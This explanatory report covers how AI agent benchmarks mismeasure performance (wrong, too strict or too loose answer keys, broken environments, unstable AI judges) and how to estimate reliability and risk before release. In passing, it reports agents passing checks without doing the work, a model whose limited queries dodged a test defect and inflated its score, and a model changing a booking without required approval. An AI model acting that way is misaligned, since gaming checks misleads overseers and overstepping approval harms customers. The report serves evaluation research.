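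| Broken environment | The task asks for the battery level of a machine without a battery | Lowers it, or raises it if the software discards failed runs |
| Unstable rubric | An AI judge gets new criteria every time | Moves it up or down from one evaluation to the next |

### Wrong keys

The $1,628 case comes from the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, who list it among the shop tasks although it concerns flights. A customer asked the agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. It had made all five expected tool calls, and the final database was correct. But the program failed the run because the reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included reservations the customer was cancelling.

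Some benchmarks contain many faulty answer keys. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined two tests of whether AI systems can turn a plain-language question into a database query. An AI agent flagged suspicious tasks, and people with database expertise decided which ones contained errors. They found errors in 263 of 498 tasks (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev and 76 of 121 (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow. One question asked about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query also counted kindergarten. Another reference query swapped latitude and longitude, so it looked up the weather in the wrong place.

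These percentages include ambiguous questions, and a faulty task doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict. To measure the effect on scores, the researchers took 100 tasks from the larger BIRD set, corrected the 48 that needed it, and ran 16 systems on both versions. On average, 16.4 answers per system went from wrong to right and 8.0 went from right to wrong. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to joint first, while the former leader fell to seventh. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.32, where 1 means an identical order.

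With 100 tasks and a fresh run of every system, chance probably caused some of these changes. But the researchers also traced specific changes to errors in the answer keys. In several tasks, the annotators had forgotten to remove duplicates before counting. Systems that counted correctly had lost points, while one that made the same mistake as the annotators had gained them.

Correcting a key can be difficult. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) audited a benchmark in which agents collect data from several sources, load it into a data warehouse and build tables from it. For 30 columns, no reasonable query reproduced the values in the key. One column was supposed to mark posts by "the most influential user", but the key matched only users with a reputation score of 995, who ranked 306th, even though other users had scores above 87,000.

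Three engineers then wrote their own queries for the 30 columns without seeing the key. On average, each pair agreed on only 57.8% of the columns. Zanoli and colleagues removed the columns because any new key would have been arbitrary. Having a second person attempt the tasks before release, as recommended earlier for the refund key, would probably have exposed the problem.

### Keys that are too strict

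Wrong values caused only a small part of the errors in that benchmark. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 660 columns that didn't match the key, and Zanoli and colleagues attributed 33.0% of these mismatches to the benchmark: 23.6% to rigid comparison, 4.8% to ambiguous descriptions and 4.5% to wrong values. One task asked for a country's growth rate, and all 178 values in the column failed because the agent gave decimals and the key had percentages. For Aruba, the agent gave 0.0441 and the key had 4.41.

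After the corrections, 66 of the 203 tables passed (32.51%), up from 46 (22.66%). Relaxing the comparison alone accounted for 15 of the 20 extra passes. A second agent's score rose from 20.20% to the same 32.51%.

Zanoli and colleagues also report that 82.7% of the 81 failed tasks they audited contained at least one benchmark error. But most of those tasks contained the agent's own mistakes as well, and the corrections turned only 20 of the 157 failed tables into passes.

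Strict programs also reject correct work in other benchmarks. In the audit of computer-use benchmarks, WebArena's answer matching rejected a correct list of five book recommendations, and OSWorld's checks missed valid alternative solutions in 8 of 57 runs. The Berkeley leaderboard failed some runs over punctuation or over fields unrelated to the request. Vaghasiya and colleagues inspected 25 failed conversations there, of which 20 were labeled "state mismatch". The program uses that label both for trivial differences and for agents that left out a required action, so a developer has to open each run to tell which occurred.

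### Keys that are too loose

In one case from the same audit, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent handed the case to a person without calling the return tool. The answer key included no database changes, so the agent passed. The annotators counted this as a false pass because the customer didn't get the returns. If the policy forbade the returns, handing over the case may have been reasonable.

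Testers can measure how loose a benchmark's answer keys are by running an agent that does nothing. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found that such an agent passes 5 of 115 shop tasks in the original τ-bench, because those tasks require neither a change to the database nor any particular words in the reply. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stops immediately scores 6.0% on the shop tasks and 38% on the airline tasks. An agent that scores 50% on the airline tasks is therefore only 12 points ahead of one that does nothing.

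This fault is avoidable. *MultiVerse* (2026), a newer benchmark, tested an agent that calls no tools and always sends the same uninformative reply. The agent passed none of the benchmark's 397 tasks.

A scoring program can also give credit for work the agent didn't do. Zhang and colleagues audited ComtradeBench, their own benchmark, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The scoring program checked the format of the submission and the agent's own log, but never compared the records with the real ones. Invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct records. An empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648.

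The software around the models also hid the problem by retrying failed requests and removing duplicates. A simple script without any AI scored 96.8 out of 100, compared with 97.5 for two leading models. Zhang and colleagues then made the models handle retries and duplicates themselves and scored the actual records. Scores for eight models that had looked almost alike now ranged from 0 to 0.974. The fault doesn't seem typical, since theirs was the only one of the nine benchmarks they examined that relied mainly on format and the agent's own report.

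Agents sometimes satisfy a check without doing the task.

### Broken environments and lost runs

A task can also fail because the test environment doesn't work. The battery question in the table came from OSWorld, whose virtual machine has no battery. On AssistantBench, one agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another. All five wrong verdicts on that benchmark involved tasks that the environment had made impossible.

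Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) adapted τ-bench for Japanese in *J-tau* and found that about 10% of τ-bench's airline and shop tasks were still invalid after earlier corrections. In some, the customer had several payment cards and the instructions didn't say which to use, so the agent passed only if it happened to pick the card in the answer key. On the six repaired airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 27.8% to 77.8%. The switch to Japanese doesn't explain the rise, because the model scored lower in Japanese on the other airline tasks.

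Their other finding had the opposite effect. When a model returned an empty response or a malformed tool call, the software treated it as a technical fault, retried up to three times, and then left the run out of the average. That is reasonable when the connection fails, but here the model was failing. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended 75 of its 150 airline runs with empty responses, yet it scored 93.3%, the highest of the 11 models compared. When Yano and colleagues counted such runs as failures, it scored 28.7%, the lowest. The scores of most strong models changed by only a few points.

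Software can also wrongly count ungraded runs as failures. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, reanalysed the published logs of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). On τ-bench's airline tasks, HAL compared a general-purpose agent with one built for calling tools, using the same nine models for each. The general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower on the 41 tasks that involved the database.

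τ-bench grades a run only when the conversation formally ends, for example when the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The general agent often sent one last message and quit, so the grading program never ran and the software recorded a zero. Only 51% of its runs had received a grade, compared with 98% for the tool-calling agent. When Liu graded the rest, the general agent's score rose from 30% to 43%, and the overall gap became a tie.

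Part of that rise depends on loose answer keys, because most of it came from tasks that require no change to the database, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that do require a change, the general agent improved from 28% to 33%. Those gains are more convincing because the logs record the agent making the required change. The general agent still trailed the other design with seven of the nine models.

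The HAL logs contained another error that could mislead anyone studying the steps an agent took. The grading program replays the reference actions to work out the correct final state, and the software had saved those actions as if the agent had taken them. The reference actions appeared in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, yet the log contained the complete correct sequence. A test for whether the agent skipped an identity check would pass such a run.

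Changing the grading program can also change leaderboard rankings. One announced correction to τ²-bench's bank tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In the phone-support tasks, a newer version of the program misread four old files and rebuilt the test without the simulated customer's tools. The program still printed a result for those files, with scores 59 to 82 points lower.

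HAL's maintainers confirmed Liu's findings about their leaderboard and added warnings in October 2026, but did not change the published scores. Liu recommends that leaderboards state what share of runs was graded and which version of the grading program produced each score. Readers who saw "30%, with 51% of runs graded" would have known not to trust the comparison.

### Unstable rubrics

LiveMCPBench had the highest error rate in the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, and its scores were also hard to reproduce. When the auditors ran the same agent 23 times on the same 95 tasks, its scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks. The mean was 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

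The standard scoring software asks a language model to write a list of key points for each task, then asks a judge whether the agent met them. It generates a new list for every evaluation, so the same work can be scored against a stricter list in one evaluation than in another. The software uses the steps people wrote for each task only if it fails to generate a list.

The agent also behaved differently from one run to the next, and the experiment can't separate that from changes in the judging. To separate them, the researchers would have to save one set of runs and score it repeatedly. The total variation is still large. If each task had an independent 69.4% chance of passing, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points, slightly less than the observed figure. A team that fixed its rubric in advance would at least know that every agent had been judged by the same criteria.

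### Checking the records first

Vaghasiya and colleagues addressed these problems with Tool-Veritas, the system described earlier in which an AI judge can't overturn a failed record check. They tested it with six models on 70 tasks each, and its verdicts matched experts' verdicts in 401 of 420 runs (95.5%). All 19 disagreements were false fails.

It is encouraging that the system passed none of the runs the experts failed, but there were only 55 of these, so the true share of wrong runs it passes could still be about 5%. The developers also chose the tasks, and they point out that the different tasks and models rule out a controlled comparison with the benchmarks they audited.

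The false fails were spread unevenly. Tool-Veritas passed all 66 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct runs but failed 6 of GPT-4o-mini's 64. The official scores, 94% and 82%, were 12 points apart, but the experts found a gap of only about 3 points.

### Correcting a score for the evaluator's errors

If a tester knows how often an evaluator makes each kind of mistake, the tester can estimate the agent's true success rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. It needs two numbers, which the tester gets by comparing the evaluator's verdicts with human labels:

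- **Sensitivity** is the share of right episodes that the evaluator passes.
- **Specificity** is the share of wrong episodes that it fails.

The observed pass rate is made up of right episodes that pass and wrong episodes that also pass:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

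Suppose an evaluator passes 80% of a shop's refund episodes. Its sensitivity is 0.98 and its specificity is 0.60, so it rarely fails good work but passes 40% of bad work. Then

true rate = (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.58 = 69%

Of 1,000 episodes, about 690 are right and 310 are wrong. The evaluator passes about 676 of the right ones and 124 of the wrong ones, for a total of 800.

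The human labels add uncertainty. If the tester has labels for 50 right and 50 wrong episodes, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 79% for this example. More labels would narrow the interval, especially labels for wrong episodes, because the evaluator's behaviour on those is less certain.

The formula becomes useless as the denominator approaches zero. The table keeps sensitivity at 0.98 and lowers specificity.

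| Specificity | Denominator | Change in the estimate when the observed rate changes by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 1.7 points |
| 0.30 | 0.28 | 3.6 points |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 12.5 points |
| 0.02 | 0 | No estimate possible |

In the last row, the evaluator passes 98% of right episodes and 98% of wrong ones, so the observed rate is 98% however often the agent is right. The small judge that Im tested on τ²-Bench came close to this, with a denominator of about 0.05. With that denominator, a one-point change in the judge's pass rate, which could easily be chance, would move the estimate by 20 points.

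The formula can also give impossible answers, such as −125% for an observed rate of 80% and a specificity of 0.10. An evaluator that passes at least 90% of both right and wrong episodes should pass at least 90% overall, so an observed rate of 80% suggests that the measured error rates don't apply to these episodes.

The same problem is harder to notice when a tester measures an evaluator's errors on one agent and uses them to correct the score of another. Suppose a second refund agent is also right 69% of the time but writes more confident messages, so the evaluator passes 60% of its wrong episodes, compared with 40% for the first agent. The observed rate is then 86%. With the first agent's error rates, the formula gives 80%, so the second agent seems 11 points better even though both are right equally often.

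Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such differences with real models. On biology exam questions, one AI judge had a denominator of 0.094 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.382 for answers from Qwen 2.5. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using the judge's error rates on only one of them, the comparison could favor the wrong model with high confidence. These were not agent tasks, but the uneven errors of Tool-Veritas suggest that the same can happen with agents. It is safer to label some episodes from every agent in the comparison.

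*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle real transactions, points out that when an AI judge reports no problems, a business can't put a limit on the true rate of problems without independent human data. The agent may be perfect, or the judge may miss everything. The business can only tell which by testing the judge on episodes that people know to be wrong.

Even when the correction works, it applies only to the overall rate. In the refund example, the shop learns that about 124 of the 800 passed episodes are wrong, but it still has to find out which ones.

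## How many runs does it take to trust an agent's decisions?

An agent that correctly refunds $120 today may refuse the same request tomorrow. A few repeated runs can reveal this inconsistency, but showing that a dangerous error is rare takes hundreds or thousands of different cases.

### Why the same agent decides differently

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the more likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely one.

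A small difference in wording can change which tool the agent calls, and therefore what it reads next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same programming task. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first agent looked in a single file, later put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

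Both runs used temperature 0. Computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the system is processing. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of 12 combinations of model, software and temperature ten times on 500 tasks. Within each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature 0 did not reduce the variation.

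Randomness isn't the only cause. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied agents that operate a desktop computer. One agent, based on GPT-5, completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% on all ten. The researchers tested three possible explanations:

- **Random choices.** Removing the randomness from the model's output made two small models more reliable and a third less reliable.
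- **Unclear instructions.** With clearer instructions, the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed three times out of three rose from 45% to 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 61% to 67%.
- **Changing plans.** Giving GPT-5 a plan based on its earlier runs, then refining it once, raised the 58% to 65%. Claude didn't benefit.

The researchers used the scoring programs to write the clearer instructions, so some of the gain may come from telling the agents what the programs would check. Even so, if the shop's policy doesn't specify whether day 30 counts, an agent may pay in one run and refuse in the next, and rewriting one sentence of the policy could fix that.

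### Pass@k and pass^k

Three measures describe repeated runs. Pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent has a chance θ of success on a task and its runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − θ)^k

pass^k = θ^k

Nobody knows θ, so the tester has to estimate these values from *n* runs, of which *c* succeeded. Imagine drawing *k* of the *n* runs at random. There are C(n, k) possible draws, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Of these, C(c, k) contain only successes and C(n − c, k) contain only failures. This gives the estimates

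pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose the refund agent decides correctly in 16 of 20 runs. For four runs,

pass^4 = C(16, 4) / C(20, 4) = 1,820 / 4,845 = 0.376

pass@4 = 1 − C(4, 4) / C(20, 4) = 1 − 1 / 4,845 = 0.9998

The agent will almost certainly get the case right at least once in four attempts, but it has only a 38% chance of getting it right all four times.

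A simpler "plug-in" estimate of pass^4 is (16/20)^4 = 0.41. It is too high on average, whereas the counting formula is right on average. But the counting formula gives zero whenever an agent has fewer than *k* successes on a task, so it can't distinguish between weak agents on hard tasks. Li and colleagues use the plug-in estimate in their ThinkingBox paper for this reason. It gives GPT-5.4 a pass^20 of 30.6%, although the model passed only 25.2% of tasks on all 20 attempts. The estimate is higher because it gives partial credit for tasks the model sometimes failed, so a task passed 19 times out of 20 counts as 0.95^20 = 0.36 of a task instead of zero.

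A benchmark averages these estimates over all its tasks, so two agents with the same pass@1 can differ greatly on the other measures. Here are two invented agents on ten tasks:

| Agent | pass@1 (%) | pass@4 (%) | pass^4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes eight tasks and never passes the other two | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Has an 80% chance of passing each task | 80 | 99.8 | 41 |

The first agent is easier to use safely because the shop can find the two kinds of request it always gets wrong and send them to staff, while the second agent can fail on any request.

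A high pass@k is useful when failed attempts do no harm and someone can recognise a successful one, as when a programmer tests several versions of a program and keeps the one that works. A refund agent can't make four attempts on a live account and keep the best, because each attempt may move money. For an agent that works without review, pass^k is the more relevant measure.

It also inherits any fault in the evaluator. Cao and colleagues' stricter checks, for example, more than halved GPT-5's pass^4 on τ-bench's shop tasks.

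### Twenty attempts at each task

Microsoft's ThinkingBox benchmark gave every model 20 attempts at each of its 507 tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 65.4% of attempts overall. It passed 462 tasks (91.1%) at least once, but only 128 (25.2%) all 20 times. If every task had had the same 65.4% chance of success, it would probably not have passed any task all 20 times. The average therefore combines tasks that GPT-5.4 can do reliably with 45 that it never passed.

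Microsoft's first post on the benchmark compared two models with almost equal averages, Claude Opus 4.6 at 37.9% and Kimi-K2.6 at 37.7%. Kimi passed more tasks at least once (84.2% against 70.0%), but Claude passed far more on every attempt (13.8% against 3.2%). Li and colleagues later lowered Claude's average to 32.1%, but the number of tasks it passed every time stayed at 70, compared with 16 for Kimi.

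Newer models show the same contrast. The last row of this table is a version of Qwen3.8-27B that Microsoft trained further.

| Model | Average success (%) | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 462 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 360 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 476 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 453 | 38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained further | 60.8 | 446 | 107 |

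GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have similar average success rates, but the number of tasks passed on every attempt was more than three times as high for GPT-6 Astra. A company choosing by average success would prefer GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra, even though GPT-6 Astra was reliable on 103 more tasks.

The choice can also affect which model looks cheapest. In Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt of the models compared, at about $0.13. But dividing the cost of all its attempts by the number of tasks it passed every time gave $9.76 per task, compared with $6.80 for GPT-5.4.

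The same post describes how Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B to be more reliable. The model attempted tasks in groups of eight, and each attempt scored 1 if it passed the check on the final records and 0 if it failed. Training then made the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. The model could learn nothing from comparing eight passes or eight failures, so Microsoft selected 187 training tasks, none from the benchmark, that the model sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

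After 50 training steps, the number of benchmark tasks that the model passed all 20 times rose from 38 to 107, while the number it passed at least once fell from 453 to 446. The training evidently made the model better at repeating solutions it could already find, rather than at finding new ones.

In one task, a traveller asked to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, a change that required a manager's approval. The original model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. The trained model left the booking and payments unchanged in all 20, though it failed one attempt by omitting a required tag. The training tasks used different companies and policies but the same kind of simulated customer and style of check, so the gain could be smaller in a real company.

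Some of the newest models are still inconsistent, at least when answering questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

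This exam tests question answering, not tool use, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The researchers also built it from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in a trial. So the 86% doesn't estimate how often these models would handle a refund consistently. It does show that a model can score near 100% on single tries and still be quite inconsistent.

### What a stable score can hide

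An agent's average score can stay almost constant across runs while its individual decisions change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent based on GLM-5.1 five times on the same 32 test cases. The agent's overall quality score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.9, but 16 of the 32 cases passed in some runs and failed in others. Developers who looked only at the overall score would not know which cases to investigate.

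An agent can receive the same verdict on every run while taking different actions. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave small medical agents each task five times and compared their orders for tests, drugs and referrals. With Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.7, the agent placed an order in at least one run on 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 of these tasks, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. On 22 of the 43, the benchmark failed all five runs, so the pass rates for those tasks did not show that the orders differed.

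These were small models running in compressed form, and the researchers don't claim that their rates apply to other agents. The comparison is still worth copying, because two agents with a success rate of zero can fail in different ways. An agent that always refunds $102 instead of $120 has one fault to fix, while an agent that refunds $102, then $210, then nothing is much harder to diagnose.

### How uncertain is the score?

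ThinkingBox tested each model 20 times on each of 507 tasks, for a total of 10,140 runs per model. Treating these runs as independent gives GPT-5.4's average of 65.4% a 95% interval of about ±0.9 points. That interval is too narrow for estimating how the agent would do on other tasks, because runs of the same task tend to have similar results. An agent that has passed a task 19 times will probably pass it again, so the twentieth run adds little information about its performance on other tasks.

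Li and colleagues therefore calculate the interval by resampling whole tasks, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 507 tasks at random from the 507, allowing the same task to come up more than once.
2. Keep all 20 results for every task drawn, and calculate the average.
3. Repeat this many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

For GPT-5.4, the interval is 62.2% to 68.5%, more than three times as wide as the naive interval. The 10,140 runs estimate the average about as precisely as 850 independent runs would.

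A formula shows what would narrow the interval. If *M* is the number of tasks and *N* the number of runs per task, then

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / N) / M

More runs per task reduce only the second term in the brackets, whereas more tasks reduce the whole expression. A shop with a budget of 1,000 runs will usually learn more about the agent's average success rate from 500 different requests run twice than from 50 requests run 20 times. But it needs repeated runs to find out which requests the agent handles inconsistently.

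To compare two agents, the tester should give both the same tasks and calculate the difference in their scores on each one. Hard tasks lower both scores, so the effect of difficulty largely cancels out. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering on Korean policy reports, uses this method, citing Miller (2024).

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many times each agent must run the full set of 500 coding tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement:

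| Real improvement | Runs of the full set for each agent |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 10 points | 1 |

These numbers are based on the typical variation in their experiment and the usual 5% significance level. A set of 50 similar tasks would need roughly ten times as many runs. The table covers only the variation between runs, so it can't show whether the better agent would still be ahead on a different set of tasks.

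### Errors that never appeared

Suppose the shop tests its agent on 300 refund requests and finds no forbidden writes. The true rate could still be above zero. If the agent makes a forbidden write with probability *p* on each request, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent requests is (1 − p)^n. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean result satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

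By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of forbidden writes after 300 clean runs is 3 / 300 = 1%. If the shop handles 10,000 requests a month, that could mean up to 100 forbidden writes a month. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs.

By the same reasoning, an agent that passes a task 20 times out of 20 could still have a failure rate of about 14% on that task, using the exact formula. Microsoft likewise notes that pass^20 is "not a guarantee about attempt 21".

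The runs must also be independent. If the 300 runs are 20 attempts at each of 15 requests, and the agent makes forbidden writes only when two delivery dates conflict, the shop will find nothing unless one of the 15 requests has conflicting dates. If the shop counts the runs as 15 clean requests, the result is consistent with forbidden writes on up to 18% of the kinds of request it receives. The rule also assumes that the evaluator would notice any forbidden write, so 300 clean verdicts from a judge like Im's small one, which missed every forbidden write in the labelled sample, would be very weak evidence.

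### Some errors cost more than others

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. A success rate therefore can't show which of two agents is safer. In an invented example, two agents handle payments for a shop. A wrong refusal costs the shop $5, mostly in staff time to correct it, while a wrong payment costs $500 on average, including the lost money, the investigation and a second payment to the rightful customer.

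| | Right decisions | Wrong refusals | Wrong payments | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 4% | 1% | 0.04 × $5 + 0.01 × $500 = $5.20 |
| Agent B | 92% | 8% | 0% | 0.08 × $5 = $0.40 |

Agent A is right more often than Agent B but costs 13 times as much. B is cheaper whenever a wrong payment costs more than $20, so the ranking doesn't depend on the exact cost above that amount.

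The comparison between A and B depends on B's rate of wrong payments being zero. If the shop saw no wrong payments in 300 independent cases, B's true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would raise its cost to $5.40, slightly more than A's. After 1,000 cases with no wrong payments, the upper limit is 0.3%, and B costs at most about $1.90. The rarest error in the table therefore determines how many cases the shop has to test.

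Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, go further and leave safety out of their overall reliability score. They argue that an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophically harmful the other 1% would look fine in an average, so they treat safety as a separate requirement. That is sensible when nobody can credibly estimate the cost of the harm. For refunds, the shop can at least estimate that cost, so an expected cost is more useful than a rule that forbids any risk.

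### When should the agent hand over the case?

The agent can also pass a doubtful case to a person. Suppose this costs $3 in staff time and the person always decides correctly. If *p* is the chance that the refund is due, the expected costs are:

| Choice | Expected cost | Cost if p = 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | (1 − p) × $500 | $25.00 |
| Refuse | p × $5 | $4.75 |
| Hand over | $3 | $3.00 |

Paying is cheapest when *p* is above 99.4%, refusing is cheapest when it is below 60%, and handing the case to a colleague is cheapest in between. An agent that is 95% sure the customer is right should therefore still hand the case over.

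At the same prices, handing over every case would cost $3, which is less than agent A but far more than agent B. Counting every handover as a failure would hide this, while counting every one as a success would reward an agent that never decides anything.

With a 60% threshold, the agent would refuse some customers who are more likely than not to be owed money, which should worry the shop. The threshold is this high because the $5 price of a wrong refusal leaves out what the customer loses if they then give up. If the shop raises the price to $50, the agent should refuse only when *p* is below 6%.

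The agent also needs a reliable estimate of *p*. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent's confidence should help users decide whether to act, verify or defer, and they test it for calibration and discrimination. Calibration means the agent is right in 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence. Discrimination means it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users choose which cases to hand over.

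A threshold as high as 99.4% is hard to check. By the rule of three, the shop would need about 500 independent cases above the threshold, all correctly paid, to show that the error rate there is below 0.6%.

Another possible signal is disagreement between runs. The shop could have the agent decide each case five times on a copy of the records and hand over any case where the decisions differ. This would catch many of the cases that the agent gets right only some of the time. But it would miss errors that the agent repeats in every run, such as refusing the customer on day 29 because it always counts from the order date. GPT-6 Astra, one of the most consistent models in ThinkingBox, failed 147 of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts.

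## How do companies check agents before and after release?

A shop can't wait for thousands of error-free test runs before its refund agent starts serving customers, and no test set covers every request. Cautious companies therefore release an agent in stages and give it more freedom at each one. The source of the correct answers used to check the agent changes from stage to stage, and so do the errors that the checks miss.

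| Stage | What serves as the answer key | An error that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Test set from real cases | Keys that people write for each case | The agent mishandles a kind of request that nobody included. |
| Tests at every change | The same keys | A fault in the test software hides a worse agent. |
| Replay of past cases | What staff decided at the time | The agent repeats a mistake that staff also made. |
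| Shadow running | What staff decide on today's requests | The agent would have misled the customer. |
| Release with human approval | The employee's approval or rejection | The employee approves without checking. |
| Monitoring | Nothing at first, then samples, complaints and reversals | The agent refuses a customer who never complains. |

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what companies do. It draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 agents and survey answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use, collected between April and November 2025. Many participants came through the researchers' professional networks, so the percentages describe early adopters better than companies in general.

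### A test set from real cases

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which a team can find in its bug tracker and support queue. A small set is enough early on because each change to a new agent tends to have a large effect. But a small set can't show that a serious error is rare. By the rule of three, an agent that passes 50 different requests could still fail 6% of similar ones. The bug tracker also leaves out failures that nobody noticed.

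Anthropic sketches a test for an agent that handles refunds. Programs check that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. The agent must use tools to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100 and send a confirmation. An AI judge then checks whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its reply on the policy it had looked up.

The sketch illustrates the kinds of check available, but a shop would need to fix it before using it. It would reject the correct refund of $120 but accept a payment of $12, and it doesn't require the identity check to come before the payment.

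The test set also needs cases in which the agent should not act. Anthropic learned this while testing web search in its Claude app. A test with only questions that need a search would favour a model that searches for almost everything, so the team added questions the model should answer from memory. Similarly, the shop's test set needs a matching request on day 31 for every request on day 29.

Many teams skip this stage. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, and 15 had no set of tasks with expected results. Those 15 relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions of an agent to different users. Of the other five, four built their sets from existing material such as logs and support tickets, and one had experts label cases from scratch. In regulated fields, where little data is public, collecting and labelling the cases took months.

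### Tests at every change

The shop runs its test set again whenever it changes the model, the agent's instructions or a tool. Developers call these regression tests, and Anthropic expects an agent to pass nearly all of them, so a drop in the pass rate signals that something has broken. Anthropic also recommends a second set of harder tasks that the agent mostly fails at first, which shows whether the agent is improving. Once the agent reliably passes a hard task, the task moves to the regression set. Descript, which makes video-editing software, runs two such sets, according to Anthropic.

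Switching an agent to a new model can make it worse. Pan and colleagues found that instructions and tests become fitted to one model's behavior, and one team had to keep older models running because newer ones could break its agent. Most teams can't tell whether a new model improves their product, according to Anthropic's *Evals for AI Agents* (2026). That page advertises a session on evaluation, so Anthropic had a reason to stress the problem.

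Even a team with good tests can misread a change in the score. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Buleandra, of Anthropic's Applied AI team, saw a newer model do much better on a test of database queries. The gain looked large enough to report to the company's researchers, but he read the transcripts first. He found that the newer model tended to limit the number of rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software. After he fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

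A score can also be too low. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Anthropic reports that the score rose to 95% after one of its researchers found several faults in the test and the team ran the model in less restrictive software. In one case, the grading program had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Anthropic is describing its own model, but both cases support its rule that nobody should take a score at face value before reading some of the transcripts.

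Developers can also spoil a test set by tuning the agent to it. If they rewrite the agent's instructions until every test passes, they may have fixed only those cases. The shop can guard against this by holding back some cases that nobody looks at during development.

Researchers at Princeton recommend repeating tests at regular intervals to detect declines in performance that would otherwise go unnoticed. The shop could discover, for example, that a supplier had changed the model. Because the tests reuse the same requests, they wouldn't show that customers had started asking for something new.

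### Replay and shadow running

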